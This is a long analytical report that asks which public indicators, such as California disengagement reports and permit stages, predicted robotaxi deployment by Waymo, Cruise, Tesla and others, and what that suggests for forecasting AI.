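# Which leading indicators predicted autonomous driving deployment, and what they suggest for AI

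## What deployment means and how to judge an indicator

Autonomous driving is the use of sensors and software to do the work of a human driver. Waymo started in 2009 as Google's self-driving car project, according to its *Sharing our safety framework for fully autonomous operations* (2020). From about then, investors, regulators, journalists and forecasters tried to predict from public signals when driverless cars would arrive and which companies would run them. They looked at test miles, permits, patents, money raised, and how often a human had to take over. Nobody could be sure which of these signals to rely on, because driverless cars had not yet arrived.

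By September 2026, Waymo offered driverless rides in 14 American cities (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*), and a few other companies run services in the United States and China. We can therefore check which of the old indicators were right and which were wrong. AI also produces many numbers that go up, and people who want to know when AI systems will take on some kind of work, and whose systems will do it, have the same trouble telling which numbers are informative.

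### Who is driving

People have used "self-driving" for four different arrangements. With driver assistance, the car steers or keeps its speed while a human in the driver's seat watches the road. Super Cruise, a hands-off feature from the carmaker General Motors (GM), works this way. In testing with a safety driver, the system does all the driving, but a person in the vehicle watches it and can take over. Driverless testing has no safety driver, and any passengers usually ride free. When the CPUC (the California Public Utilities Commission, which licenses passenger services) admitted Waymo to its driverless pilot programme, Waymo could carry the public in test cars with no driver but could not charge them. In a paid driverless service, or robotaxi service, a passenger hails a car, pays, and rides with no staff on board.

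The usual technical vocabulary comes from SAE International, an engineering standards body. SAE's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) lists six levels: no driving automation (Level 0), driver assistance (1), partial (2), conditional (3), high (4) and full driving automation (5). The online guide *Driving Automation Definitions* explains what the person in the car has to do at each level. Up to Level 2, that person is driving, however much the car helps with steering and speed. At Level 3, the person is not driving but has to take over when the system signals. At Level 4, safety no longer depends on the person, but the system works only within an operating area, meaning the streets, speeds, weather and hours for which its makers designed it. Level 5 has no such limit.

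The levels are a poor measure of progress. A level applies to whichever feature is switched on and reflects what the system was designed to do, which may differ from how well it does it. A Level 4 prototype with an engineer behind the wheel is as much Level 4 as a Waymo taxi with an empty driver's seat. The guide describes a stated level as a developer's promise to the public, which a company can make years before it can keep it.

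The outcome to predict should be something an outsider can see. Deployment here means that members of the public ride, normally for a fare, in vehicles with no human driver or safety monitor on board. California's regulators use the word more loosely. IoT World Today's *California Allows Cruise, Waymo to Provide Autonomous-Vehicle Ride Service* (2022) describes four kinds of passenger permit, including a "Drivered Deployment" permit that lets a company charge for rides but requires a safety driver in the car. The CPUC (2022) gave that permit to Waymo and Cruise in February 2022, and neither company's service under it counts as deployment here.

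The definition also excludes privately owned driverless cars because nobody sells them yet, as Truslow and Higgins of the Eno Center for Transportation, a US research group, point out. It requires only that nobody in the vehicle is there to take over, so people elsewhere can still help. According to *Learning for deployment of robotaxis at scale* (Skogsmo and Beiker, 2025), every known robotaxi service keeps a link to a control centre, where staff can provide remote assistance by answering queries from the car or guiding it when its software cannot resolve a situation.

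Without a precise definition of deployment, it is easy to get the date wrong. In a story on Tesla's robotaxis, Claims Journal (2026) put the start of Waymo's driverless rides in the Phoenix area in late 2018. Waymo launched its ride-hailing app then, but New Atlas reported that every vehicle had a safety driver. The general public got driverless rides in October 2020. An error of nearly two years in the outcome date can make a useless indicator look predictive.

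### How the services arrived

Waymo took eleven years from the founding of the Google project to reach deployment, and it spent the last five taking small steps. In October 2015 Steve Mahan, a blind man, rode through Austin in Firefly, a small car with a top speed of 25 miles per hour, on what Waymo (2020) counts as the first ride of its kind on public roads. Waymo started an early rider programme near Phoenix in 2017 and launched the Waymo One app in late 2018. Bloomberg News' *Waymo begins fully driverless rides in Arizona* (2020) reports that from the summer of 2019 a few hundred early riders travelled without safety drivers, under nondisclosure agreements. During 2020 between 5 and 10 percent of Waymo's rides were driverless.

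Waymo opened driverless rides to the public near Phoenix on 8 October 2020, which this report uses as its deployment date. All rides were to be driverless at first, but Waymo planned to bring back some cars with a human operator later that year to add capacity and cover a larger area. The driverless share of rides was therefore expected to fall as the service grew, so it can be a misleading measure of progress.

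San Francisco came next, where Cruise, controlled by GM, was ahead. Cruise had offered the public free driverless rides since February 2022, according to Future Transport News' *Cruise to operate commercial driverless service in San Francisco*. On 2 June 2022, CPUC's *Resolution TL-19137* (2022) allowed it to charge for them. According to the CPUC's announcement, Cruise could run only 30 cars on selected streets, at no more than 30 miles per hour, from 10 p.m. to 6 a.m., and never in heavy rain or fog.

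On 10 August 2023, the CPUC (2023) let both Cruise and Waymo charge for driverless rides at any hour. Until then, Waymo could charge in the city only with a safety driver on board. One commissioner, John Reynolds, said the agency did not yet have the data to compare these vehicles with human drivers. Eleven weeks later, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), whose permits companies also need, suspended Cruise's deployment and driverless testing permits, effective immediately, after a crash in which a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian (California DMV, *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension*, 2023). Cruise never resumed driverless passenger rides, and in December 2024 GM (2024) announced that it would stop funding the robotaxi work, citing an increasingly competitive market and the time and money needed to scale up.

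Tesla opened a robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025, but human supervisors rode in the front seats, so it was not deployment by the definition above. The company's first rides without a monitor came on 22 January 2026, in "a few" cars, according to its head of AI, as Claims Journal reported. In August, the whole Austin fleet seemed to be running without monitors, according to Bonk's *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised* (2026). By 3 September, the service had reached five more cities in Texas and Florida, and Tesla had put its first Cybercabs, which have no steering wheel or pedals, on Austin's streets. Tesla was still far behind Waymo, with about 200 cars without safety drivers compared with more than 4,000, according to ABC News' *Musk launches steering-wheel-free taxi service* (2026).

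Even under a fixed definition of deployment, a service can be more or less open to the public. In Dallas, Waymo began in February 2026 with people from an interest list and let anyone hail a car from 4 August, according to Waymo's *From the road* (2026). According to Waymo, San Antonio, San Diego and Tampa made the same change on 14 October. Riders from an interest list are members of the public, so the earlier date counts. An analyst who mixes the two kinds of opening will see a burst of growth that partly reflects wider access in cities that were already open.

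The Chinese search company Baidu announced in August 2022 that it had permission to charge for fully driverless rides in parts of Wuhan and Chongqing. Skogsmo and Beiker report that by the summer of 2025 Pony.ai, which has operations in both California and China, ran a public robotaxi service in several Chinese cities but none in the United States. So whether a firm has succeeded can depend on the country.

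### Leading indicators and vanity metrics

Economists have long classified statistics by when they move relative to the business cycle. In the United States, the number of permits for new homes tends to fall before a recession, employment falls during it, and the average length of unemployment often keeps rising after the recovery has begun. Building permits are therefore a leading indicator, employment a coincident one, and the duration of unemployment a lagging one. Permits lead because a builder must get and pay for one before starting construction, and seldom applies without intending to build.

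A leading indicator of autonomous driving deployment changes before deployment does and helps predict it. The time between the two changes is the lead time. The number of paid driverless rides is a coincident indicator, since it is more or less a measure of deployment itself. Crash statistics are a lagging indicator, because cars must drive in a city for some time before there is enough data to show that they are safer than human drivers there. Skogsmo and Beiker note that by 2025 Waymo's driverless cars had significantly lower crash rates than human drivers in Phoenix and San Francisco, but the comparison was not yet statistically significant in Los Angeles and Austin, where they had driven less.

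A vanity metric is a measure that can rise or look impressive without the outcome getting any closer. The entrepreneur Eric Ries popularised the term around 2009 and in his 2011 book *The Lean Startup*, where he warned founders against figures like total registered users, which can go up every month while the business is failing. When GM announced that it was giving up on robotaxis, it also reported that drivers were logging over 10 million miles a month with Super Cruise. That figure may be a fair measure of how many people like the feature, but it was not a sign that robotaxi deployment was approaching, since GM had just ended its own robotaxi effort.

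A measure can also stop being a good one once people make it their target, an effect known as Goodhart's law. Chris Urmson, the chief executive of the self-driving company Aurora, thought this was happening to disengagements, the occasions when a test car drops out of autonomous mode and the human takes over. In *The fuzzy numbers for tracking AV progress*, he complained that teams had a reason to keep the number low because California published it, even though a very low number could also mean that the cars were driving on roads too easy to learn from. He thought distance driven was a better measure, but added that miles on an empty freeway are easy to collect and teach less than miles in a busy city. Outsiders would judge Aurora by these numbers too, so Urmson was hardly neutral, but the mechanism he describes is plausible.

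### Four tests, and a problem with all of them

Each kind of signal can face the same four questions:

1. Did the measure move before deployment?
2. Did it separate the firms that deployed from those that did not?
3. Did it give the date or the scale?
4. Could firms raise it without getting closer to deployment?

An ideal indicator would get three yeses and a no on these tests. Probably none does, but an imperfect one can still be worth watching. One example is the point when a company starts carrying the public with a safety driver on board. Waymo One reached it a little under two years before Waymo's deployment, and Tesla's Austin service reached it seven months before Tesla's. The step came first in both cases, but it was a poor guide to dates, since Waymo's lead time would have put Tesla's unmonitored rides in the spring of 2027. Firms can also take the step without going further. Tesla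 started a taxi service in the San Francisco Bay Area in 2025 as well, and by January 2026 it had not even applied for a permit to test without safety drivers in California, according to Claims Journal. Two companies are too few to show whether the step distinguishes firms that go on to deploy from those that don't.

An indicator's usefulness also depends on whether the forecaster wants to know when deployment will start, which firms will deploy, or how fast deployment will grow afterwards. Someone who picked Cruise in early 2022 was right about the firm and the timing, but would have been wrong to bet on its growth. Waymo opened near Phoenix in October 2020, and in May 2025 it served Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin. Sixteen months later it was in 14 cities. A correct forecast of the opening date would not have predicted either the slow expansion or the speedup that followed.

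It is hard to judge indicators in hindsight because there are very few firms. Suppose eight companies test cars and two of them end up with public services. A meaningless indicator that ranks the eight at random has a 1 in 28 chance of putting those two on top. With thirty such indicators, each independent of the others, the chance that at least one does this is about two in three. People have proposed many indicators for autonomous driving, so some will fit the record by luck.

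The data don't help much with this because they come mostly from the companies. Waymo publishes the crash comparisons for its own cars, and when outsiders most needed to hear about its driverless trips, the first riders had signed away the right to describe them. There is little independent research, and some of it has ties to the industry. Pony.ai supported Skogsmo and Beiker's study, and the ride-hailing company Lyft paid for Truslow and Higgins's.

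Hindsight also affects which indicators seem predictive. Before October 2023, Cruise was considered a very close contender to Waymo. An analyst in August 2023 would have counted both companies as successes and looked for what they had in common. In December 2024, the same analyst would have counted Cruise as a failure and looked for what set it apart from Waymo. The analyst would no doubt have found something, even though almost none of the earlier data had changed. Tesla, which many people wrote off for relying on cameras alone, may yet succeed and force analysts to revise their explanations again.

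One partial remedy is to rely on the values people could see at the time, and what they concluded from them, rather than on figures compiled later. Another is to ask whether there is a reason for a measure to come before deployment, as there is for building permits to come before construction. A pattern with a mechanism behind it can still be a coincidence, but that is less likely.

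## Disengagement reports

From 2014 until 2026, California required companies that tested autonomous vehicles on its public roads to report their disengagements to the DMV each year. Journalists and analysts divided each company's test miles by its disengagements and ranked the results. Outsiders often used this number, miles per disengagement, to judge who was ahead, although the top-ranked companies repeatedly said it meant very little.

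### What companies had to count

The California Code of Regulations' *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode* defined a disengagement as a deactivation of autonomous mode because the technology had failed or because safe operation required the test driver to take immediate manual control. For cars with nobody at the wheel, it meant that safety required switching the technology off. Companies reported by 1 January on the twelve months to 30 November, so the figures for "2020" run from December 2019 to November 2020. For each disengagement, they had to give the type of road, a plain-language description, and whether the car, the test driver, a remote operator or a passenger had initiated it. They also had to give each car's monthly autonomous miles.

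Miles per disengagement is the total of those miles divided by the number of disengagements. Some companies preferred to report the inverse. Waymo (2019), for example, announced 0.09 disengagements per 1,000 miles for 2018, or one every 11,017 miles.

Each company decided for itself which events met the definition. Safety drivers often take over because the car seems about to make a mistake, and engineers may later simulate the scene and conclude that the car would have avoided it. According to The Robot Report's *Autonomous vehicles drove more than 9M miles in California in 2023* (2024), some companies might report such a takeover and others might not. TechYes described a Cruise car that ran a red light after its safety driver took over, which Cruise did not report. Reported events could also be trivial. Google's first report listed 341 disengagements, of which 272 were technology failures,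 a category that included broken wires and odd sensor readings, according to the advocacy group Consumer Watchdog.

The reports left out a lot of driving. California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test* (2026) explains that companies did not have to report tests on private roads, in other states or in simulation, or tests of systems below Level 3. They also did not have to report disengagements while driving under a deployment permit, so once a company got permission to run a public service, its driving in that service was no longer in the data. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 3061* (2024) would have extended the reports to deployed vehicles from July 2025, but the governor vetoed it in September 2024.

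### The yearly figures

Steve Crowe of The Robot Report, a trade publication, compiled the reports in *Waymo autonomous vehicles leave Apple in the dust* (2019) and *Cruise, Waymo lead way in Calif. autonomous vehicle testing* (2021). The table shows miles per disengagement for the most relevant companies.

| Company | 2017 | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 5,596 | 11,017 | 13,219 | 29,945 |
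| Cruise | 1,254 | 5,205 | 12,221 | 28,520 |
| AutoX | – | 191 | 10,685 | 20,367 |
| Pony.ai | – | 1,022 | 6,476 | 10,738 |
| Nuro | – | 1,028 | 2,022 | 5,034 |
| Zoox | 283 | 1,923 | 1,596 | 1,627 |
| Apple | – | 1.1 | 118 | 145 |

Tesla has no row because it reported little testing. In 2016 it reported 182 disengagements in 550 miles, most of them over one weekend, according to IEEE Spectrum's *The 2,578 Problems With Self-Driving Cars*. It reported no testing for 2017, 2018 or 2020. Its customers' cars used a Level 2 system, which the rule did not cover.

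The early figures improved even faster than those in the table. IEEE Spectrum reported that Cruise went from over 500 disengagements per 1,000 miles in June 2015 to under 3 in September 2016. Apple's jump from 1.1 to 118 miles per disengagement between 2018 and 2019 is harder to attribute to better engineering. A change in what Apple counted seems more likely, and the reporting rule allowed one.

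After 2020, the top of the ranking became erratic. In 2021, AutoX led with 50,100 miles per disengagement and the Chinese ride-hailing company DiDi reached about 41,000, but each had only one disengagement, according to IDTechEx's *California DMV Disengagement Stats Are In* (2022). Cruise reached 41,700 that year. In 2023, Zoox reported four disengagements in 710,409 miles, or one every 177,602 miles. In 2025 it reported 20 in 1.2 million miles, or one every 60,682, according to Consumer Watchdog's *New CA DMV Numbers Show Uber Robotaxi Partner Nuro Could Not Go*. Nuro fell from 2,044 miles per disengagement in 2024 to 646 in 2025, the year before it was due to start a robotaxi service with Uber.

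Secondary sources don't always agree on these numbers. For 2017, Claims Journal gave Zoox 14 disengagements in 2,244 miles, or 160 miles per disengagement, not 283. The DMV keeps only the last two years of reports on its website and sends older ones on request, according to *04 CA DMV Mileage and Disengagement Reports* (Tan, 2022), an archive of the originals. Many people who quote the older figures are probably copying them from someone else's table.

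### Could anyone tell Waymo from Cruise?

In 2020, Waymo had 21 disengagements in 628,839 miles and Cruise had 27 in 770,049, so Waymo drove 5% more miles per disengagement. But disengagements are rare and irregular, so even a system that didn't change would have more of them in some years than in others.

The usual model for such counts is the Poisson distribution, which assumes that events happen independently and at a constant average rate. A count of 21 is compatible, at the 95% level, with a true average of anything from 13.0 to 32.1. Dividing Waymo's miles by those two numbers gives the range for its miles per disengagement. The same calculation for four companies gives:

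| Company, 2020 | Disengagements | Miles per disengagement | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 21 | 29,945 | 19,600 to 48,400 |
| Cruise | 27 | 28,520 | 19,600 to 43,300 |
| AutoX | 2 | 20,367 | 5,600 to 168,000 |
| Pony.ai | 21 | 10,738 | 7,000 to 17,300 |

The intervals for Waymo and Cruise are almost the same. The two companies had 48 disengagements between them, and Waymo drove 45% of their combined miles. If their systems were equally good, Waymo's expected share would be 21.6 disengagements, and it had 21. To show that a 5% gap was real, each company would have needed roughly 3,200 disengagements, or more than 90 million test miles each at those rates.

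Larger differences were detectable in the data. Waymo was better than Pony.ai on this measure, since their intervals don't overlap. AutoX had only two events, so it could have been better than Waymo or worse than Pony.ai.

These intervals are also too narrow because disengagements are not really independent. One software fault can cause a string of them in a few days, as Tesla's weekend in 2016 suggests. No interval can correct for differences in what companies count.

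### Did the ranking pick the right companies?

Disengagement reports predicted deployment better than their critics might expect. In 2019, Brad Templeton, a software entrepreneur who had once advised Google's car project, reviewed the 2018 reports in 4brad's *What do California disengagement reports tell us?* He called disengagements a "messy statistic", but thought that only Waymo and Cruise had numbers suggesting real capability, with Zoox coming up behind. All three companies later carried members of the public in cars without drivers.

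The 2019 and 2020 rankings also predicted deployment fairly well. Among the companies in Crowe's table for both years, the top four each year were Waymo, Cruise, AutoX and Pony.ai, in that order. Waymo and Cruise deployed in the United States, and AutoX and Pony.ai deployed in China. AutoX had opened a driverless service to the public in Shenzhen by early 2022, according to IDTechEx.

The 2020 ranking also failed to predict some outcomes. Zoox was tenth but has since opened a service in Las Vegas, as eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good, Even the Skeptics Are Running Out* reports. Argo AI, which Ford and Volkswagen backed, was fifth and closed in 2022. Baidu and Tesla were not on the list, and both have since deployed. The ranking also could not separate Waymo from Cruise, the comparison an investor would have cared about most.

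Most of the 29 companies in the 2020 table were carmakers, chip firms and suppliers that weren't trying to run a taxi service, so ranking Waymo above them was not hard. Test miles alone would have done as well, since the four companies with the most in 2020 (Cruise, Waymo, Pony.ai and Zoox) all went on to deploy. It is not clear that dividing miles by disengagements improved the prediction.

### Did it give the date?

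Waymo's miles per disengagement rose before deployment, and by Crowe's account 2020 was the sixth straight year of improvement. But the 2020 figures came out on 9 February 2021, four months after Waymo opened its driverless service near Phoenix. The latest figure available in September 2020 was 13,219 miles for 2019, up 20% from the year before, after a 97% rise the previous year. A careful reader of the reports would therefore have seen Waymo's improvement slowing a month before it deployed.

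There was also no particular disengagement rate at which a company was ready to deploy. In its coverage of the 2017 reports, Insurance Journal (2018) wrote that regulators had not decided how safe autonomous vehicles must be before companies could introduce them in large numbers, and suggested that this might be a decade or more away. Cruise opened to the public in February 2022 after a year in which it averaged 41,700 miles per disengagement. Zoox opened in Las Vegas in a year when it averaged 60,682 in California.

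Comparing the disengagement rate with human crash rates doesn't help predict deployment either. An analyst at the research firm IDTechEx estimated in Edge AI and Vision Alliance's *Mixed Messages on MaaS Market Readiness* that an average American driver has a collision about once every 200,000 miles. Waymo has deployed without reaching that many miles per disengagement. The rates aren't comparable because most disengagements would not have ended in a crash. Templeton made this point about Cruise in 4brad's *California Disengagement Reports tell us a little more*. He thought Cruise would hardly open a driverless service if its cars were heading for a likely crash every 40,000 miles.

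### Waymo's rate got worse while its service grew

In 2021, Waymo had 292 disengagements in about 2.3 million miles, or roughly one every 8,000 miles, compared with one every 29,945 miles the year before. That drop in miles per disengagement is far too big to be chance. IDTechEx put Waymo seventh in its ranking.

Hawkins's *Fewer robot cars are driving more miles in California* reports that Waymo blamed a new vehicle. IDTechEx blamed San Francisco, where Waymo had greatly increased its testing. The city has more cyclists, pedestrians and traffic than the suburbs Waymo was used to. Both explanations are plausible, and we can't separate their effects using the published totals. Neither means that the software had become worse at what it did before. IDTechEx wrote that not all miles are equal and that Waymo was still getting closer to a commercial service.

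Waymo's miles per disengagement recovered only partly, to 17,311 in 2023 and 19,234 in 2025, so it still had over 50% more disengagements per mile in 2025 than in 2020. Meanwhile, its driverless mileage grew from 74,000 miles in Phoenix in 2020 to more than 39 million across Phoenix, San Francisco and Los Angeles in 2024, according to the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS).

One reason is that the reports stopped covering Waymo's best driving. California DMV's *Over 4 Million Test Miles Logged by Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders* (2025) shows that test miles in the state fell from 9.1 million in 2023 to 4.5 million in 2024. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority's *Conceptual Safety-Focused AV Permitting Framework* says this was probably because Waymo had moved more of its operations from testing to deployment. The remaining data would then mostly cover driving that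 still needed testing, such as in new vehicles or on unfamiliar streets. A company that keeps taking on harder problems can therefore show little improvement on this measure for years.

Cruise's score was misleading in the opposite direction. For the year to November 2023, Cruise reported no disengagements in 583,624 miles with a safety driver, the best possible score, but it lost its permits because of a crash that same year. The miles with a safety driver were a small part of Cruise's driving by then, since its cars had also covered more than 2 million test miles with nobody at the wheel. The Robot Report said it was unclear why Cruise, AutoX and Mercedes-Benz had all reported zero.

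### What researchers found in the data

Several groups of researchers have studied the reports, mostly to learn why disengagements happen. In *Autonomous Vehicles*, Dixit, Chand and Nair (2016) used the earliest reports and found that test drivers took 0.83 seconds on average to take over. Drivers reacted more slowly as miles accumulated, which the researchers attributed to growing trust. If they are right, the number of disengagements depends partly on how much a driver trusts the car.

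*Hands off the wheel in autonomous vehicles?* (Banerjee et al., 2018) analysed 5,328 disengagements over 1.1 million miles from 12 manufacturers, and traced 64% of them to the machine-learning systems that perceive the road and decide what to do. *Autonomous vehicles' disengagements* (Favarò, Eurich and Nader, 2018) covered the reports from 2014 to 2017, found the data fragmentary and criticised the regulations behind the reports. Neither study could test whether the disengagement rate predicted deployment, because nobody had deployed autonomous vehicles yet.

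Later work had more data but the same weakness. *Trends in Autonomous Vehicle Performance* (Kohanpour, Davoodi and Shaaban, 2025) sorted about 39,000 disengagements, nearly all from 2019 to 2022, into six classes. Test drivers started 77% of them. The largest classes were "operator takeover" (39%) and planning errors (17%). Chi-squared tests, which check whether two classifications are related, gave strong results for both the location and the cause of a disengagement, but with so many events even a weak relationship would pass.

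The sample is also poorly suited to studying robotaxis. Toyota, Apple and Mercedes-Benz account for 61% of the disengagements and Waymo for under 3%, so a pooled study mostly describes companies that never ran a robotaxi service. The mileage column has errors too. It lists about 11,000 miles for Cruise over the whole period, but Cruise drove 831,039 miles in 2019 alone, according to The Robot Report's *Self-driving vehicles drove nearly 2.9M test miles in California*.

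Researchers may not learn much from the descriptions. In the 2022 and 2023 reports, companies gave a distinct description in only 4% of cases, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Understanding Safety Challenges of Vehicles Equipped with ADS* (2024). The companies seem to have mostly pasted in stock phrases, although the rule asked for enough detail for a non-technical person to understand what happened. The department also found that human drivers started 86% of disengagements on average, sometimes only out of caution.

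### The companies' case against it

Kyle Vogt, who co-founded Cruise, in 2020 called it "a myth" that disengagements give a meaningful signal of readiness for commercial deployment. Government Technology pointed out that a year later his colleague Robert Grant wrote that Cruise was proud of its new figures. Grant added that Cruise had driven more than 60,000 miles between disengagements in the second half of 2020, with none in the last three months.

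In 2019 Waymo presented its lower disengagement rate as evidence that its cars were getting better at handling unusual situations. But in 2021 it said the metrics had limited value for assessing its system or comparing it with others, because its test programme covered different vehicles, software, places and aims.

Waymo was top of the ranking when it complained in 2021, and Cruise was near the top when Vogt complained, so their objections are hard to dismiss as excuses for poor results. They also had a substantive point, because miles driven in different places aren't equally difficult. Vogt had said in 2017 that a minute of testing in San Francisco was worth about an hour in the suburbs. Taken literally, that would have put Cruise far ahead of Waymo in 2018, even though Cruise had half as many miles per disengagement. Nobody has a reliable way to convert between city and suburban miles,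 but Waymo's 2021 results suggest that they aren't equivalent.

A company could improve the figure by driving on easy roads, which Urmson complained about, or by moving difficult tests to another state, reading the definition narrowly or driving very little. It could even discourage its safety drivers from taking over when in doubt, which would be dangerous, though there is no good evidence that any company did this.

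Disengagement reports were useful mainly because there was no alternative. In 2020, Claims Journal called them a selective snapshot, but also the only standardised measure of the technology that the American public could see. An expert quoted by Government Technology said much the same and warned that disengagement numbers did not necessarily show progress without a lot more context. The reports did force companies to disclose how many cars they were testing and how far they drove, and without them outsiders would have relied on press releases.

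The California DMV never endorsed the rankings, and its *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders Report a Record 9 Million Test Miles* (2024) said that disengagement reports were not meant for comparing companies or drawing broad conclusions about what the technology could do.

### What replaced the reports

On 28 April 2026, California adopted rules that end disengagement reporting, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). The rules also set minimum test mileages for permits. California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* says that disengagement reports "did not provide meaningful safety insights" and that commenters had asked for a measure that left out routine takeovers.

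The department also described the old rule as covering any deactivation, including precautionary ones, but the rule's text counted only failures and takeovers that safety required. After more than a decade, the department's description still did not quite match its own rule, so it is not surprising that companies read the rule differently.

Companies now report several things instead:

- **System failures:** malfunctions that stop the system from driving reliably and lead the test driver to take over.
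- **Immobilisations:** cases in which a driverless car gets stuck and needs someone to intervene.
- **Hard braking:** as proposed in February 2026, a slowdown of at least 3 metres per second (about 7 miles per hour), with deceleration above 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second, on roads with a limit of 35 miles per hour or more.
- **Miles travelled:** in deployment as well as in testing.

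They must also report crashes and any notices that police issue for traffic violations.

What a company reports depends on its permit, according to California DMV's *AV Reporting Requirements* (2026). Companies report hard braking only for testing. A robotaxi company with a deployment permit reports miles, immobilisations, crashes and police notices.

Hard braking should be harder to fudge than disengagements because it depends on a physical threshold, not on someone's opinion of what would have happened. But it leaves a large gap because it excludes roads with speed limits below 35 miles per hour, which include many city streets. Reports of system failures still depend on the company's judgment of whether a driver took over because of a malfunction or out of caution. The count of miles in deployment may be the most useful measure for outsiders, but it reflects the size of an existing service,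 so it can't predict when one will start.

Crash reporting under the new rules began at once, police could issue the notices from 1 July, monthly reporting began on 26 August, and the first quarterly reports were due by 30 September 2026. The last of the old annual reports covered the period to November 2025, so there may be no comparable figures for the months in between. The new measures are too recent to check against later deployment, and they cannot be extended back to the years when Waymo and Cruise were preparing to launch.

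## Permits and licences

Since 2014, companies have needed a permit from California to test self-driving cars on the state's public roads, and further permits to remove the safety driver, carry passengers and charge fares. Permits leave companies less room for interpretation than disengagements do, because a company either holds a permit or doesn't, and two state agencies publish the lists. People usually quoted the number of companies with permission to test, which was the least useful figure on the lists.

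### Seven permits from two agencies

The DMV decides whether a vehicle may drive itself on public roads. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority's *Resolution Approving the Conceptual Safety-Focused Autonomous Vehicle Permitting Framework* (2025) describes its three permits:

1. **Testing with a safety driver:** the company may carry members of the public but not charge them.
2. **Driverless testing:** the same, with nobody at the wheel.
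3. **Deployment:** the company may offer its technology commercially, with or without a safety driver depending on the permit.

The CPUC decides whether a company may run a passenger service with those vehicles. It has two pilot programmes, in which rides are free, and two deployment programmes, in which the company may charge. Only one programme of each kind requires a safety driver. The pilots date from 2018, and CPUC (2020) added the paid programmes in November 2020. According to the CPUC's *Autonomous Vehicle Passenger Service Programs*, a company needs the DMV's deployment permit before it can enter either paid programme, and for driverless service it must also submit a passenger safety plan.

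None of these permits was a test of driving skill. Applicants told the DMV where and when their vehicles could operate, and certified themselves that the vehicles were safe there. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority, which had lobbied for stricter permits, correctly complained that neither agency set a minimum safety standard.

There is still reason to expect the later permits to predict something, because few companies would apply for one unless they thought their system was nearly good enough. Without a safety driver, nobody in the car can prevent a crash, and a serious one could end the company's programme. Testing with a safety driver carries much less risk, so a permit for it is weak evidence of how good the system is.

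### The count of permit holders

In September 2014 the DMV issued its first 29 permits, each for an individual car. Google received 25, and Audi and Mercedes-Benz two each, according to The Verge Today's *Google's self-driving cars and others get permits to drive in California*. Later counts are of companies, so the 2014 figure to compare with the 30 permits in 2025 is three.

| Date | Companies testing with a safety driver | Companies allowed to test without one |
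|---|---|---|
| September 2014 | 3 | – |
| October 2018 | 60 | 1 |
| December 2019 | 65 | 1 |
| Spring 2021 | 56 | 7 |
| February 2024 | 38 | 6 |
| June 2025 | 30 | 6 |
| Autumn 2026 | 26 | 6 |

The 2018 and 2019 figures come from The Verge Today (2018) and Streetsblog California's *DMV to Allow Testing of Autonomous Light Duty Trucks on CA Roads* (2019), and the 2021 figures from Paso Robles Daily News' *DMV authorizes WeRide to test driverless vehicles in San Jose*. The 2024 count is from The Robot Report and the latest from California DMV (2026). The California Assembly Transportation Committee's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) gives 36 holders in June 2026 and a past high of 58, which is hard to reconcile with the 2019 figure of 65.

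The number of companies testing with a safety driver fell by 60% between December 2019 and autumn 2026, but autonomous passenger trips in San Francisco rose from 3,576 in March 2022 to 400,731 in December 2024. By June 2026, Waymo was giving about 315,000 paid rides a week in California, according to Road to Autonomy's *100% of California's Paid Robotaxi Rides Belong to Waymo* (2026).

The permit count peaked in 2019, before anyone had deployed, and fell steadily as the service grew, so it was a misleading sign of progress. It probably rose with the industry's enthusiasm and fell as the industry consolidated.

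Nine of the 30 companies in California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Testing Permit Holders* (2025) had dropped off the list by October 2026, including the parts supplier Valeo, the driver-assistance firm Mobileye and the chip designer Black Sesame. None of the nine had permission to test without a driver. Five companies joined. Two others, Baidu's Apollo and AutoX, seem to have changed their names, since they are no longer listed but AutoMo and Tensor now hold permits for the same areas and conditions.

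The count may soon rise because of trucks rather than robotaxis. California began allowing tests of heavy autonomous trucks in 2026, and Aurora and Kodiak received the first permits that August (Popa, 2026, *California's first self-driving trucks are already testing*).

### How many companies passed each stage

The agencies publish only current permit holders, so the counts below combine lists and reports from different years. Two counts are marked "at least" because companies that gave up early no longer appear on the lists.

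| Permit | Companies that have held it | Names |
|---|---|---|
| DMV: testing with a safety driver | at least 65 | – |
| DMV: driverless testing | 8 | AutoX, Baidu, Cruise, Nuro, Pony.ai, Waymo, WeRide, Zoox |
| DMV: deployment | 5 | Cruise, Mercedes-Benz, Nuro, Waymo, Zoox |
| CPUC: free rides, safety driver | at least 9 | Aurora, AutoX, Cruise, Ghost Autonomy, Motional, Nuro, Waymo, WeRide, Zoox |
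| CPUC: free rides, driverless | 4 | Cruise, Waymo, WeRide, Zoox |
| CPUC: paid rides, safety driver | 2 | Cruise, Waymo |
| CPUC: paid rides, driverless | 2 | Cruise, Waymo |

Only two of at least 65 companies, or 3%, went on to charge for driverless rides in California. The largest drop was at driverless testing, which at most one company in eight reached. The CPUC rows draw on CPUC's *Autonomous Vehicle Program Permits Issued* and Road to Autonomy's review of each company's status in August 2026.

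Reaching that stage was also the best predictor of deployment anywhere in the world. Six of the eight companies have since opened driverless services to the public: Waymo, Cruise and Zoox in the United States, and AutoX, Baidu and Pony.ai in China. A seventh, WeRide, won permission in October 2025 to run paid driverless rides in Abu Dhabi, according to AutoConnectedCar (2025). As of August 2026, the eighth, Nuro, was not authorised to carry paying passengers without a driver. All eight had their permits by October 2021, before most of them had opened a driverless service, so the permits could have been used to predict deployment at the time.

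Of the 57 or more other companies, only Tesla has clearly deployed. May Mobility might also count, since it has launched robotaxi services in Atlanta and in Arlington, Texas, while holding only the entry-level permit in California.

Driverless testing permits identified Baidu, which was missing from the 2020 disengagement ranking, and Zoox, which ranked only tenth. They did not distinguish Waymo and Cruise from companies that opened service much later, and they did not identify Tesla.

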